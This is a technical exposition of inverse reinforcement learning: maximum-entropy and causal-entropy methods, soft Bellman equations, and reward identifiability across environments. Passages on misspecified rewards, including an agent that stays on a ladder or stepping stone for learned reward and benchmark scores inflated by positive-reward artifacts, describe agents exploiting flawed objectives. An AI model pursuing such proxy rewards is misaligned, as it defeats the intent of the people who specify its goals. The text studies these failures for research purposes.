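where q(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the transition probabilities along the way. The 2008 paper reached this formula by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues derive it without that assumption, by looking for the distribution that matches the averages and is otherwise as close as possible to q. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_τ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/q(τ)).

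Their counterexample is a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. Suppose it has two states, with rewards of ln 3 and 0. The formula puts 75% of the visits in the first state, but the 2008 passes put 50% in each, whatever the rewards are, so the learner would follow the wrong gradient. Yet the actual share would be 50%, because actions have no influence in this world, so the formula itself is at fault. The usual fix is to use causal entropy.

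For trajectories of L states, with undiscounted rewards on the states, the exact calculation is

α₁(s) = p₀(s)e^{r(s)}, α_{t+1}(s′) = e^{r(s′)} Σ_{s,a} α_t(s)T(s′ | s, a),

β_L(s) = 1, β_t(s) = Σ_{a,s′} T(s′ | s, a)e^{r(s′)}β_{t+1}(s′),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. α_t(s) adds up the weight of every way to arrive in s at step t, and β_t(s) that of every way to continue from there. The probability of being in s at step t is α_t(s)β_t(s)/Z. If the demonstrations differ in length, the learner can pad the short ones with a dummy state.

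Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on a slippery 4-by-4 grid with 50 demonstrations. The total true value lost over all starting states was 55 for the exact version, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a 2010 revision. More demonstrations did not bring the exact version's loss to zero. Even an optimal policy fails to reach the goal in about 18% of runs on this grid, and the loss disappeared only when the researchers removed the failed runs from the data.

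They also repeated the route experiment with 19,359 taxi trips from Porto. The exact algorithm predicted routes best, while the 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both did far worse than choosing the shortest route. This doesn't overturn the Pittsburgh result, because Ziebart and colleagues had restricted the routes and used their own implementation. But a poor result from code based on the published passes may be weak evidence about the maximum entropy principle.

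### One distribution, many rewards

The example of the cup on the table with two routes shows how little the maximum entropy principle determines about the reward. If the demonstrator takes the person-side path in 86% of trips, that percentage already fixes the distribution over the two paths, so maximizing entropy adds nothing. Weights of 2 and 1 still fit exactly as well as weights of 6 and 4. Snoswell and colleagues describe the reward weights as unique. The distribution is unique, but the weights are unique only if no weighted combination of the features has the same total on every available trajectory.

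In practice, the search procedure determines which of the equally well-fitting weights the learner picks. If the search starts at zero, every gradient step points along (2.70, −3.60), the difference between the two paths' feature totals, and the search stops at weights of 0.24 and −0.32, which also fit the 86%. The learner has inferred that the demonstrator likes the cup near the person. On the second table, these weights give the person-side path a probability of 96%. The correct figure is 73% if the true weights are 2 and 1, and 2% if they are 6 and 4. The demonstrations provide no evidence for the learner's confident prediction on the second table, even though it comes from fitting the least committed distribution on the first.

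What counts as "least committed" also depends on a baseline policy. Snoswell and colleagues show that if all trajectories have the same length, maximum entropy is a special case of relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2011 method that stays as close as possible to a baseline policy. Maximum entropy uses a baseline that picks every action equally often. If the baseline driver instead took the toll route in 10% of trips, a driver who takes it in 20% would get a toll weight of +0.81 rather than −1.39, which would indicate a liking for toll roads. Either baseline may be sensible, but the driver's record can't determine which one to use.

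### Rewards from neural networks

A neural network can replace the weighted sum of features. The gradient keeps its form, with D_E(s) for the demonstrator's average number of visits to s:

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ_s (D_E(s) − D(s)) ∇r_θ(s).

θ stands for all the network's parameters, and ∇r_θ(s) is the direction in which changing them raises the reward of s. Training raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than predicted and lowers the reward of states she visits less often than predicted. For a linear reward, ∇r_θ(s) is φ(s), which gives the earlier formula.

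Gleave and Toyer point out that the original justification no longer holds for a nonlinear reward, because there is no fixed list of features to match, although the method still seems to work well in practice. Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, one of the first extensions to nonlinear rewards, learned rewards for grid worlds from pixels. A neural network doesn't need anyone to list the features, but it can reward things that merely happen to accompany the demonstrator's choices.

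For larger problems, the backward and forward passes become impractical. Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method for simulated and real robots, instead estimates the predicted term from sample trajectories. It draws these from a policy trained alongside the reward and weights each one by exp(reward) divided by its probability under that policy. Sampling removes the need to know the dynamics, but the method still assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

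## Causal entropy when outcomes are random

Suppose a demonstrator can choose a safe action with reward 0, or a gamble with reward +2 or −2, each equally likely. Both average 0, so someone who cares about average reward has no reason to prefer either. The trajectory formula nevertheless makes the gamble more likely. It gives the safe trajectory a weight of e⁰ = 1, winning a weight of ½e² = 3.69, and losing a weight of ½e⁻² = 0.07. The gamble therefore has a total weight of 3.76 and a probability of 3.76/4.76, or 0.79.

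The formula reweights random outcomes as if the demonstrator had chosen them. It multiplies the weight of winning by e² and the weight of losing by e⁻², so 98% of the predicted gambles are wins, which no policy could produce because the coin is fair.

This distorts the inferred reward too. Suppose the learner knows what the gamble pays and must infer the safe action's value from a demonstrator who takes each action half the time. Under the trajectory model, an even split requires equal weights, so the learner concludes that the safe action is worth ln 3.76, about 1.32. Given a later choice between the safe action and a guaranteed payment of 1, it takes the safe action, for a regret of 1. The error is negligible for small stakes but grows quickly as the stakes increase.

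| Payoffs of the gamble | Probability of the gamble if the safe action pays 0 | Inferred value of the safe action after an even split |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 or −0.2 | 0.505 | 0.02 |
| +2 or −2 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| +10 or −10 | 0.9999 | 9.31 |

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) explain in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that the trajectory model wrongly lets the agent choose the next state, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that state's probability. Here, guaranteeing a win incurs a penalty of ln 2 = 0.69, which reduces the payoff from 2 to 1.31.

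The trajectory model can favor a risky action even when its average reward is far worse than that of a safe one. Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), in which an agent can reach a goal by a sure two-step path or try a one-step shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. If the goal gives a reward of 10 once on arrival and γ = 0.9, the sure path is worth 9. The trajectory model values the shortcut at 10 − 0.69 = 9.31 and gives it a probability of 58%, although its average reward is −45. Making the bad outcome a thousand times worse would not change this probability, because the outcome's weight is already practically zero.

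The model also fails to predict how people respond to bad luck. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) describes an agent that crosses a grid while wind sometimes pushes it off course. A model that discounts the chance of being pushed off course does not predict that the agent will correct its path afterward.

### Counting only the demonstrator's choices

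The entropy of a whole trajectory combines uncertainty about what the demonstrator does with uncertainty about what happens as a result. If she gambles half the time, her choice contributes ln 2 = 0.69, and the coin contributes another 0.35 because it adds 0.69 in half the rounds. Even if the learner keeps the coin fair, it can raise the total above 1.04 by predicting more gambles. The total is highest when it predicts a gamble two thirds of the time.

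Causal entropy leaves out the second part. It is the sum, over all steps, of the uncertainty about each action given only what had happened before it:

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S₁, …, S_t, A₁, …, A_{t−1}).

The double bar distinguishes causal entropy from the ordinary conditional entropy H(A | S), which measures how uncertain the actions are given all the states, including later ones. In the gamble, the conditional entropy is zero, since a final payoff of 0 reveals the safe action and any other payoff reveals the gamble. The causal entropy is 0.69, the uncertainty about the demonstrator's choice, because she did not know the payoff when she chose.

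### The soft Bellman equations

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The learner looks for the policy that maximises

H(π) = E[−Σ_t γ^t ln π(a_t | s_t)]

subject to μ(π) = μ_E, with the action probabilities in each state adding up to 1. E denotes the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. Ziebart and colleagues do not discount in their paper, but Gleave and Toyer discount later entropies at the same rate as later rewards. The transition probabilities T stay fixed in either version, so the learner can no longer match the demonstrator's features by changing her luck.

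As with the trajectory formula, the next step is to attach multipliers θ to the feature constraint:

L = E[Σ_t γ^t (θ·φ(s_t, a_t) − ln π(a_t | s_t))] − θ·μ_E.

For given weights, the last term is constant. The remaining terms define a planning problem in which each action earns a reward r = θ·φ and a bonus of −ln π, which is larger for actions the policy rarely takes.

The easiest way to solve this is to start at the last step, where the policy in state s has to maximise

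Σ_a π(a | s)[r(s, a) − ln π(a | s)].

Setting the derivatives to zero makes π(a | s) proportional to exp(r(s, a)). With this policy, the sum equals ln Σ_a exp(r(s, a)), which is the highest value the agent can get from s. One step earlier, each action earns its own reward plus the discounted average of these values, and the same calculation applies. Working back to the start gives the soft Bellman equations:

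Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a)V(s′),

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

If the task has a fixed number of steps, then Q, V and π also depend on the step, and V is zero after the last one.

Replacing the second line with V(s) = max_a Q(s, a) would give the ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal policy. The log-sum-exp is a softer maximum. For two actions with Q-values of 10 and 0, it is 10.00005, so the second action barely matters. If both Q-values are 0, it is 0.69, because the agent gets the entropy bonus for choosing between the actions at random.

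In the gamble example, Q is 0 for the safe action and ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0 for the gamble, so each action gets a probability of 0.5, whatever the stakes. The learner correctly infers from an even split that the safe action is worth 0. In the shortcut example, Q is 9 for the sure path and −45 for the shortcut, so the policy almost never takes the shortcut.

The trajectory model averages exp(V) over the possible next states and then takes the logarithm, which gives good outcomes too much influence. The causal model averages V itself, so it assumes that the demonstrator cares only about the average. If she dislikes risk and picks the safe action 79% of the time, the learner again infers a value of about 1.32 for the safe action, this time because it attributes her caution to a higher reward.

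### When the two methods agree

If every action has only one possible outcome, there is no luck to misread, and the two methods give the same distribution. This is easy to check without discounting and for a fixed starting state s₀. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities:

P(τ) = exp(Σ_t [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]).

Because the next state is certain, Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}). Substituting this makes every V cancel except the first:

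P(τ) = exp(Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)) / exp(V(s₀)).

This is the trajectory formula, with exp(V(s₀)) as the normalising constant Z. In the road network with three equal routes from A to B, two of which share a road to a junction, V is ln 2 at the junction and 0 on the third road. The driver therefore heads for the junction with probability 2/3, as before. The causal policy and the Bayesian method both choose one action at a time, but the causal policy takes into account all the ways to continue, while the Bayesian method used only the best one.

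For the same reason, the toll weight that the causal method infers still depends on how many free routes are on the map.

### The algorithm

The learner alternates between finding the policy for the current weights and correcting the weights:

1. Average the feature totals in the demonstrations to get μ_E, and set θ to zero.
2. Working backwards from the last step, use the soft Bellman equations to calculate Q, V and π for the current θ.
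3. Working forwards from the starting states, use π and T to calculate the probability of each state and action at each step. Multiply these probabilities by the features and add them up, with discounting, to get the predicted μ.
4. Add a small multiple of μ_E − μ to θ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until μ is close enough to μ_E.

Steps 1, 4 and 5 are the same as for the trajectory method. A solution with finite weights exists only if a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can match μ_E. Otherwise the weights can grow without limit, as they did for the driver who never used a toll road.

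When the record is small, luck can still affect the result through step 1. Suppose the only feature is the payoff, and the demonstrator gambles in four rounds out of eight, winning three times and losing once. Her average payoff is 0.5 per round. Under the true dynamics, every policy has an average payoff of 0, so step 4 raises θ forever. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the constraints can be met if the learner calculates both sides with the known transition probabilities. Here, that means counting each gamble at its average payoff of 0 rather than at its observed payoff.

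Another solution is to choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable given the recorded states. For an even split between the two actions, this likelihood is the same for every θ, so her winning streak has no effect. The two approaches give the same weights if the transitions in the record occur exactly as often as T predicts. *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching* (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues, 2016) compared them on drivers who divided their attention between two tasks. They did about equally well with a lot of simulated data, but their results differed significantly with small samples and real drivers. Both also beat fitting a policy directly, especially when the control task changed.

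### How well it predicts

Ziebart and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee on log loss also holds for a learner that predicts each action from what has happened so far. The adversary can now pick any policy that matches the feature expectations, but the states follow the known dynamics. In the gamble, every policy has the same average payoff, so the adversary can pick any of them. Predicting 50% for each action gives a log loss of 0.69 per round whatever the demonstrator does. The trajectory model predicts 79% for the gamble, so its log loss is 1.56 per round if she always plays safe.

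They also compared the two models in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each liked or disliked being in the same cell as each of the others. Moves failed with a probability between 0 and 80%, depending on the agent. In each of six settings, the learner trained on five sequences of 40 steps and was tested on one. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the trajectory model.

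The result is credible because the agents did not follow the causal model's formula. The researchers made them imperfect by varying how far ahead the agents planned. But the experiment was small, and the learner knew the dynamics exactly. The researchers also tested prediction here, and did not report how close the inferred preferences were to the true ones.

A second experiment did use the true reward to judge the results. The researchers generated five noisy runs of a simulated helicopter trying to hover and learned a cost function from them. The best controller under the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function had an optimal policy that matched the imperfect demonstrations. The true cost was quadratic, and the learner matched all the quantities that determine it, so its model was not missing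 any reward features.

### Links to reinforcement learning

Step 2 of the algorithm is a reinforcement learning problem in its own right. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[Σ_t γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − (1/β) ln π(a_t | s_t))].

With β = 1, the solution is the soft Bellman policy. Causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore amounts to assuming that the demonstrator follows such a policy and inferring its reward. As in the Boltzmann model, changing β has the same effect on the policy as rescaling the reward.

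This link makes it possible to use standard reinforcement learning software when there are too many states for a table. Adversarial IRL, a 2018 method by Fu, Luo and Levine that Gleave and Toyer explain in detail, combines it with a discriminator like the one in adversarial imitation. Here, D is the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator rather than the learner, and it has a special form:

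D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

Training adjusts f to improve the classification. The policy receives ln D − ln(1 − D) as its reward, which simplifies to f − ln π. This gives the entropy-regularised objective with f as the reward. If training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator's and D is 1/2 everywhere, so f = ln π = Q − V.

For a demonstrator who chooses between payments of 1 and 0, f is −0.31 for the first and −1.31 for the second. The difference of 1 is right, but both values are lower than the payments by V = 1.31. In longer tasks V varies from state to state, so f mixes the reward with the value of what can follow, which depends on the dynamics. Adversarial IRL tries to separate them by splitting f into a reward for each state and a correction. Gleave and Toyer prove that this recovers, up to a constant, a reward that depends only on the state. The proof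 requires a condition on how states connect and training that reaches the best possible solution. It also requires each action to have a single outcome, so it doesn't cover the random outcomes for which causal entropy is needed.

Such a method can also score well on benchmarks without learning the right reward. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to keep going without falling over, an agent can look competent if it gets a fixed positive reward at every step until the episode ends. Some network designs force the learned reward to be positive, so they can do well on this task whatever they learn from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend avoiding this problem by comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

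### Constraints and large populations

Some researchers have used causal entropy to infer constraints when the main reward is already known. Randomness matters here, since a driver may avoid the edge of a road because of a rule or because the car might skid. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, account for this risk, but their algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of states. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of states with neural networks and report better results than earlier methods in tests on a grid world, five robotic tasks and a traffic simulation.

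*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the principle to large populations in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others. In simulations of spreading malware and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched those of the simulated experts.

### The reward is still ambiguous

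Correcting the treatment of chance can leave more rewards consistent with the demonstrations. Suppose the safe action is known to have a reward of 0, but the rewards for winning and losing the gamble are unknown. Under the causal model, an even split between the two actions fits rewards of +2 for a win and −2 for a loss, +10 and −10, or 0 and 0. It also fits a demonstrator who likes losing, with −2 for a win and +2 for a loss. Of these, the trajectory model fits only 0 and 0, because its mistaken treatment of chance makes the gamble more likely than the safe action under all the others.

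The ambiguity matters when the odds change. With a coin that wins 90% of the time, the demonstrator would gamble with probability 0.83, 0.9997, 0.5 or 0.17, depending on which of the four rewards is correct. Watching the demonstrator with this coin would distinguish the rewards. But in tasks with several steps, some different rewards produce the same soft Bellman policy whatever the odds. For example, adding a value to the reward for entering each state and subtracting it on leaving doesn't change the policy.

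## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

If two rewards produce the same policy in an environment, no record of behaviour in that environment, however long, can distinguish them. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind, free of sampling error, would determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a learner can work out the demonstrator's policy and the dynamics by counting if it sees every action in every state often enough. Identifiability then depends on how much the exact policy and dynamics reveal about the reward.

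### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour under a given behavioural model. If the demonstrator chooses perfectly, Ng and Russell's inequalities define this set. Amin and Singh add a lower and an upper limit on each reward, which makes the set a bounded region with flat sides. Behaviour in a second environment adds more inequalities, and only rewards that satisfy all of them stay in the set.

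No observation of a perfect demonstrator can determine the reward's scale or level, so Amin and Singh fix both by convention, rescaling every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). If two rewards still differ after rescaling, they lead to different optimal behaviour in at least one environment. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity between such rewards experimental, because the right experiment can remove it.

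The size of the feasible set depends on the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models, so its results hold for any algorithm that relies on one of them.

A single formula makes the comparison easy. Let v(s) be the value of state s under the model, and let g(s, a) be the shortfall of action a, meaning the amount by which Q(s, a) lies below v(s). Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

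r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s, a),

where E averages over the possible next states. The models differ in what the policy reveals about g. In the table, p is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and p_max is the probability of her most frequent action there.

| Behavioural model | Shortfall g(s, a) | Still undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 for the actions she takes, any number from 0 up for the rest | v in every state, and the shortfall of every action she avoids |
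| Boltzmann-rational | (1/β) ln(p_max / p) | v in every state |
| Causal entropy | −ln p | v in every state |

If a perfect demonstrator never carries the cup over the laptop, the learner cannot tell whether she would mind doing so a little or a lot. If the demonstrator is noisy and the learner knows β, it can infer how much she minds from how rarely she carries it there.

The two noisy models leave the same ambiguity in the reward, but they can infer different rewards from the same behaviour. Suppose a driver leaves A by the junction road half the time and by route 3 half the time, and at the junction takes each of the two routes equally often. With β = 1, a Boltzmann learner infers that all three routes are equally good. A causal-entropy learner infers that route 3 is better than the other two by ln 2, or 0.69, because its model also assigns value to having a choice at the junction.

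### One free number per state

For causal entropy, the formula follows from the soft Bellman equations in two steps. The policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)].

The symbol ν replaces V because the learner observes π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that ν can be any function of the state. To see why, pick some ν, define r by the formula, and test whether V = ν solves the soft Bellman equations. Q(s, a) is then ln π(a | s) + ν(s), and

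ln Σ_a exp(ln π(a | s) + ν(s)) = ν(s) + ln Σ_a π(a | s) = ν(s),

since the probabilities add up to 1. The equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so this reward really does produce the observed policy.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. In a grid with 100 states and four actions, a reward on states and actions consists of 400 numbers. The policy has three independent probabilities per state, or 300 in total. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values of ν, one for each state.

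One permitted choice is ν = 0 everywhere, which gives r(s, a) = ln π(a | s). Under this reward, the demonstrator never acts for the sake of anything later. For example, a person may walk to the door in order to go outside, but her behaviour in that one building is also consistent with her valuing the walk to the door for its own sake.

Changing ν is potential shaping, which gives each state a potential Φ(s), adds γΦ(s′) to the reward on entering the next state and subtracts Φ(s) on leaving the current one. If ν rises by 3 in some state, that state's potential is −3, so entering it subtracts 3γ from the reward and leaving it adds 3. The two cancel along any route through the state because the reward for leaving comes one step later and is discounted by γ. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The proof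 requires the extra reward to depend on the state the agent actually reaches. This requirement matters when the dynamics change.

### Swapping the destinations

In a two-step task without discounting, the demonstrator first chooses L or R. L leads to state x and R to state y. In either state, her only option is to leave, which ends the task. Her true reward is 1 for L and 0 for everything else. An alternative reward function assigns −2 to L, 0 to R, 3 to leaving x and 0 to leaving y.

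| | L | R | Leaving x | Leaving y | Total via L | Total via R | Probability of L | Probability of L after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Rival reward | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

Both rewards give a total of 1 for L and 0 for the alternative, so the causal-entropy policy takes L with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73 under either. The rival reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of −3 at x.

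Swapping the destinations, so that L leads to y and R leads to x, leaves the totals under the true reward at 1 and 0. Under the rival, L now earns −2 and R earns 0 + 3 = 3, so the probability of L falls to 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.007. The rival still subtracts 3 for taking L, although L no longer leads to x, while R now receives the +3 associated with x without the −3 that used to offset it. If the learner assigned the −3 to arriving in x, shaping would still be harmless after the swap. But in the original environment L always leads to x, so the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the −3 belongs to taking L or to arriving in x.

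A robot that only has to imitate the demonstrator in the original environment can use either reward. After the swap, a robot that maximises the rival reward picks R and gets a true reward of 0 when it could have had 1. So an ambiguity that is harmless for imitation can be harmful once the dynamics change. Similarly, a pattern fitted to people's past decisions stops holding when a new policy changes the conditions they decide under, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades, whose effect depends on why investors trade as well as how they traded before.

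### Means mistaken for ends

The policy reveals Q(s, a) − V(s), which combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. A small error in separating the two can be disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a three-state world: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. From the common state, an attempt to reach the stepping stone succeeds with a small probability ε. From the stepping stone, the agent can stay or move to the goal, which always sends it back to the common state.

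With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The stepping stone gives a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than the common state's because the goal is one step away.

Suppose the learned reward is 95% true reward and 5% value. The stepping stone then has a reward of −0.95 + 4.85 = 3.90, and the goal has 99.95. Cycling gives an average learned reward of (3.90 + 99.95)/102 = 1.02 per step, while staying on the stepping stone gives 3.90. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average that any policy can get. In this example, the agent stays whenever value makes up more than about 2% of the mixture.

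Potential shaping with the same values would have been harmless. Shaping also gives the agent a bonus for reaching the stepping stone, but it adds nothing while the agent stays there and subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves. The conflated reward gives the bonus again at every step the agent stays.

Marklund and colleagues say an environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot visit the highly rewarding states often but can easily revisit a state that is valuable only because it leads to others. Their theorem covers only the three-state world, but they argue that the problem is wider. They point to a 2018 experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. The ladder was on the way to a key, and the agent received reward for being close to the key.

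They also show how a learner can arrive at such a reward. People choosing between two short pieces of behaviour may consider where each one leads, but a common learning method assumes that they count only the reward within each piece. If the pieces are single transitions, the method returns the value function instead of the reward, even with unlimited data. This result concerns choices between recorded behaviours, so it does not carry over directly to demonstrations. A learner that sets ν = 0 makes a related mistake, because its reward is exactly Q − V. The mistake is milder because the optimal policy for that reward is still the right one in the original environment. Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that approximations of Q − V worked poorly as rewards.

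### Observing the demonstrator under other conditions

In the two-step task, A is the reward of L minus that of R, and B is the reward of leaving x minus that of leaving y. The original policy implies only that A + B = 1. When the destinations are swapped, the demonstrator still picks L with probability 0.73, which implies that A − B = 1. The two equations give A = 1 and B = 0, which rules out the rival reward, with A = −2 and B = 3.

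A less patient demonstrator in the original environment would work too. With γ = 0.5, her choices would reveal A + 0.5B. She would take L with probability 0.73 under the true reward and 0.38 under the rival. If the task ended after the first action, her choice would reveal A alone, and the probabilities of taking L would be 0.73 and 0.12.

Amin and Singh were the first to let the learner choose the environments. They assume a perfect demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. If the learner can set up any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, it can recover the reward up to scale and level from a number of environments that grows only logarithmically. A simple case suggests why so few can be enough. The best state is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the demonstrator chooses between a third state and a lottery over those two, after which the episode ends. If she prefers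 the lottery at even odds, the third state is worth at most 0.5, and the learner can next offer a 25% chance of the best state. Ten such choices narrow the third state's worth to an interval of width 1/1,024. Amin and Singh also show that always picking the most informative environment is close to the best strategy when the learner must choose from a fixed list.

With noisy demonstrators, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who have the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics. Each policy gives the reward up to its own free function, ν₁ or ν₂. Equating the two expressions for r gives one linear equation for every pair of state and action:

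ν₁(s) − γ₁E₁[ν₁(s′)] − ν₂(s) + γ₂E₂[ν₂(s′)] = ln π₂(a | s) − ln π₁(a | s).

With N states and k actions, this gives Nk equations for 2N unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the solution and the reward are both unique apart from a constant. The assumed noise level fixes the reward's scale, which was undetermined in Amin and Singh's work. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both demonstrators, and at least one of the assumptions must be false.

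Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing, but their definition is awkward to check. Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent test. For each action a, put the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for a in the two environments. Then stack these rows for all the actions. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

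rank of the stacked matrix = 2N − 1.

The rank of the matrix is the number of independent equations. It cannot reach 2N, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The learner can compute the rank before collecting any demonstrations, since the matrix contains only the dynamics and the discount factors.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is that the stacked differences T_{a₁} − T_a between the first action and each of the others have rank N − 1, so the actions must lead to sufficiently different states. The two-step task does not meet this condition because it offers a choice in only one state. Changing the discount factor there recovers A and B but leaves a separate constant undetermined for each of the two steps. These constants do not affect any choice in this task, but they would if the demonstrator could decide how many steps to take. If the learner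 knows that the reward depends only on the state, the same rank condition ensures that a single demonstrator is enough.

Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. In a grid with 100 states, they made moves fail at random, more often in one environment than in the other, and recovered the reward up to a constant. Changing the discount factor instead of the dynamics also worked.

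These tests used exact policies. When policies are estimated, a matrix can pass the rank test even though small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how well the data determine the reward in its least constrained direction, is not tiny compared with the largest. Rolland and colleagues give a bound for estimated dynamics. With four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01 in each transition matrix, it requires this singular value to exceed 0.025.

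A deadline can substitute for a second environment in identifying a reward. If the reward stays the same over time but the task ends after a fixed number of steps, a demonstrator acts differently as the end approaches. On the last step she has no later steps to consider, so her choices directly reveal differences in immediate reward. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, give conditions under which her behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. For example, suppose each action has only one possible outcome, the demonstrator can stay in her starting state, and she can reach every other state from it within d steps. Then a horizon of at least d + 1 steps is enough, provided the learner knows her policy at each step and any reward she gets at the end.

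Each of these results assumes that the behavioural model is right. Several imperfect demonstrators can also shrink the feasible set, even in one environment.

### Preferences that behaviour never reveals

Some preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour in any environment. Suppose the wind changes direction regardless of what the agent does. The demonstrator may prefer a west wind, but she cannot cause one, so a bonus for west wind raises the value of all her options equally. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if the state includes such an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state.

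They respond with the more modest aim of acting well in a third environment. The learner can do this without knowing the exact reward, as long as every reward left in the feasible set leads to the right policy there. This holds if and only if observing a demonstrator in the third environment would not shrink the set further, which they test with a second rank condition.

In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations under four different wind distributions did not identify the reward, and adding more distributions did not help. But every reward consistent with those demonstrations led to the optimal policy under any other wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions. The demonstrations leave open whether the reward favours west wind, but this matters only if the robot can control the wind.

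### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

Identifiability results show which environments would be enough to identify a reward with unlimited data, but each demonstration takes a person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list. This makes sense when the dynamics are easy to change, for example when a laboratory can change an object's friction or a driving simulator can change the road surface.

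The method measures how much the best policy in an environment changes when the reward weights shift slightly in each direction. Demonstrations in that environment are informative about directions that change the policy a lot and useless for directions that don't change it at all, as with shaping. In the two-step task, the original environment is informative about A + B and the swapped one about A − B. Demonstrations in the original environment don't reduce the learner's uncertainty about A − B, so the swapped environment offers the most new information.

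The learner begins with a warm-up in which it goes through the available dynamics in turn, because its first estimates are too poor to guide the choice. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics from which it expects to gain the most. Villin and colleagues prove that after n demonstrations, the true reward lost in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments. The guarantee requires a reward that is linear in known features, a demonstrator who follows the causal-entropy policy with a known β, and a warm-up that uses at most half the demonstrations. In other environments, an error that further demonstrations do not reduce can remain if acting well there depends on directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

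The first experiments used random environments with 20 states, five actions and ten sets of dynamics to choose from. The ten sets differed from one another about equally in some runs and unevenly in others. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method on 1,000 new dynamics.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly different dynamics | Worst loss × 100, unevenly different dynamics |
|---|---|---|
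| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
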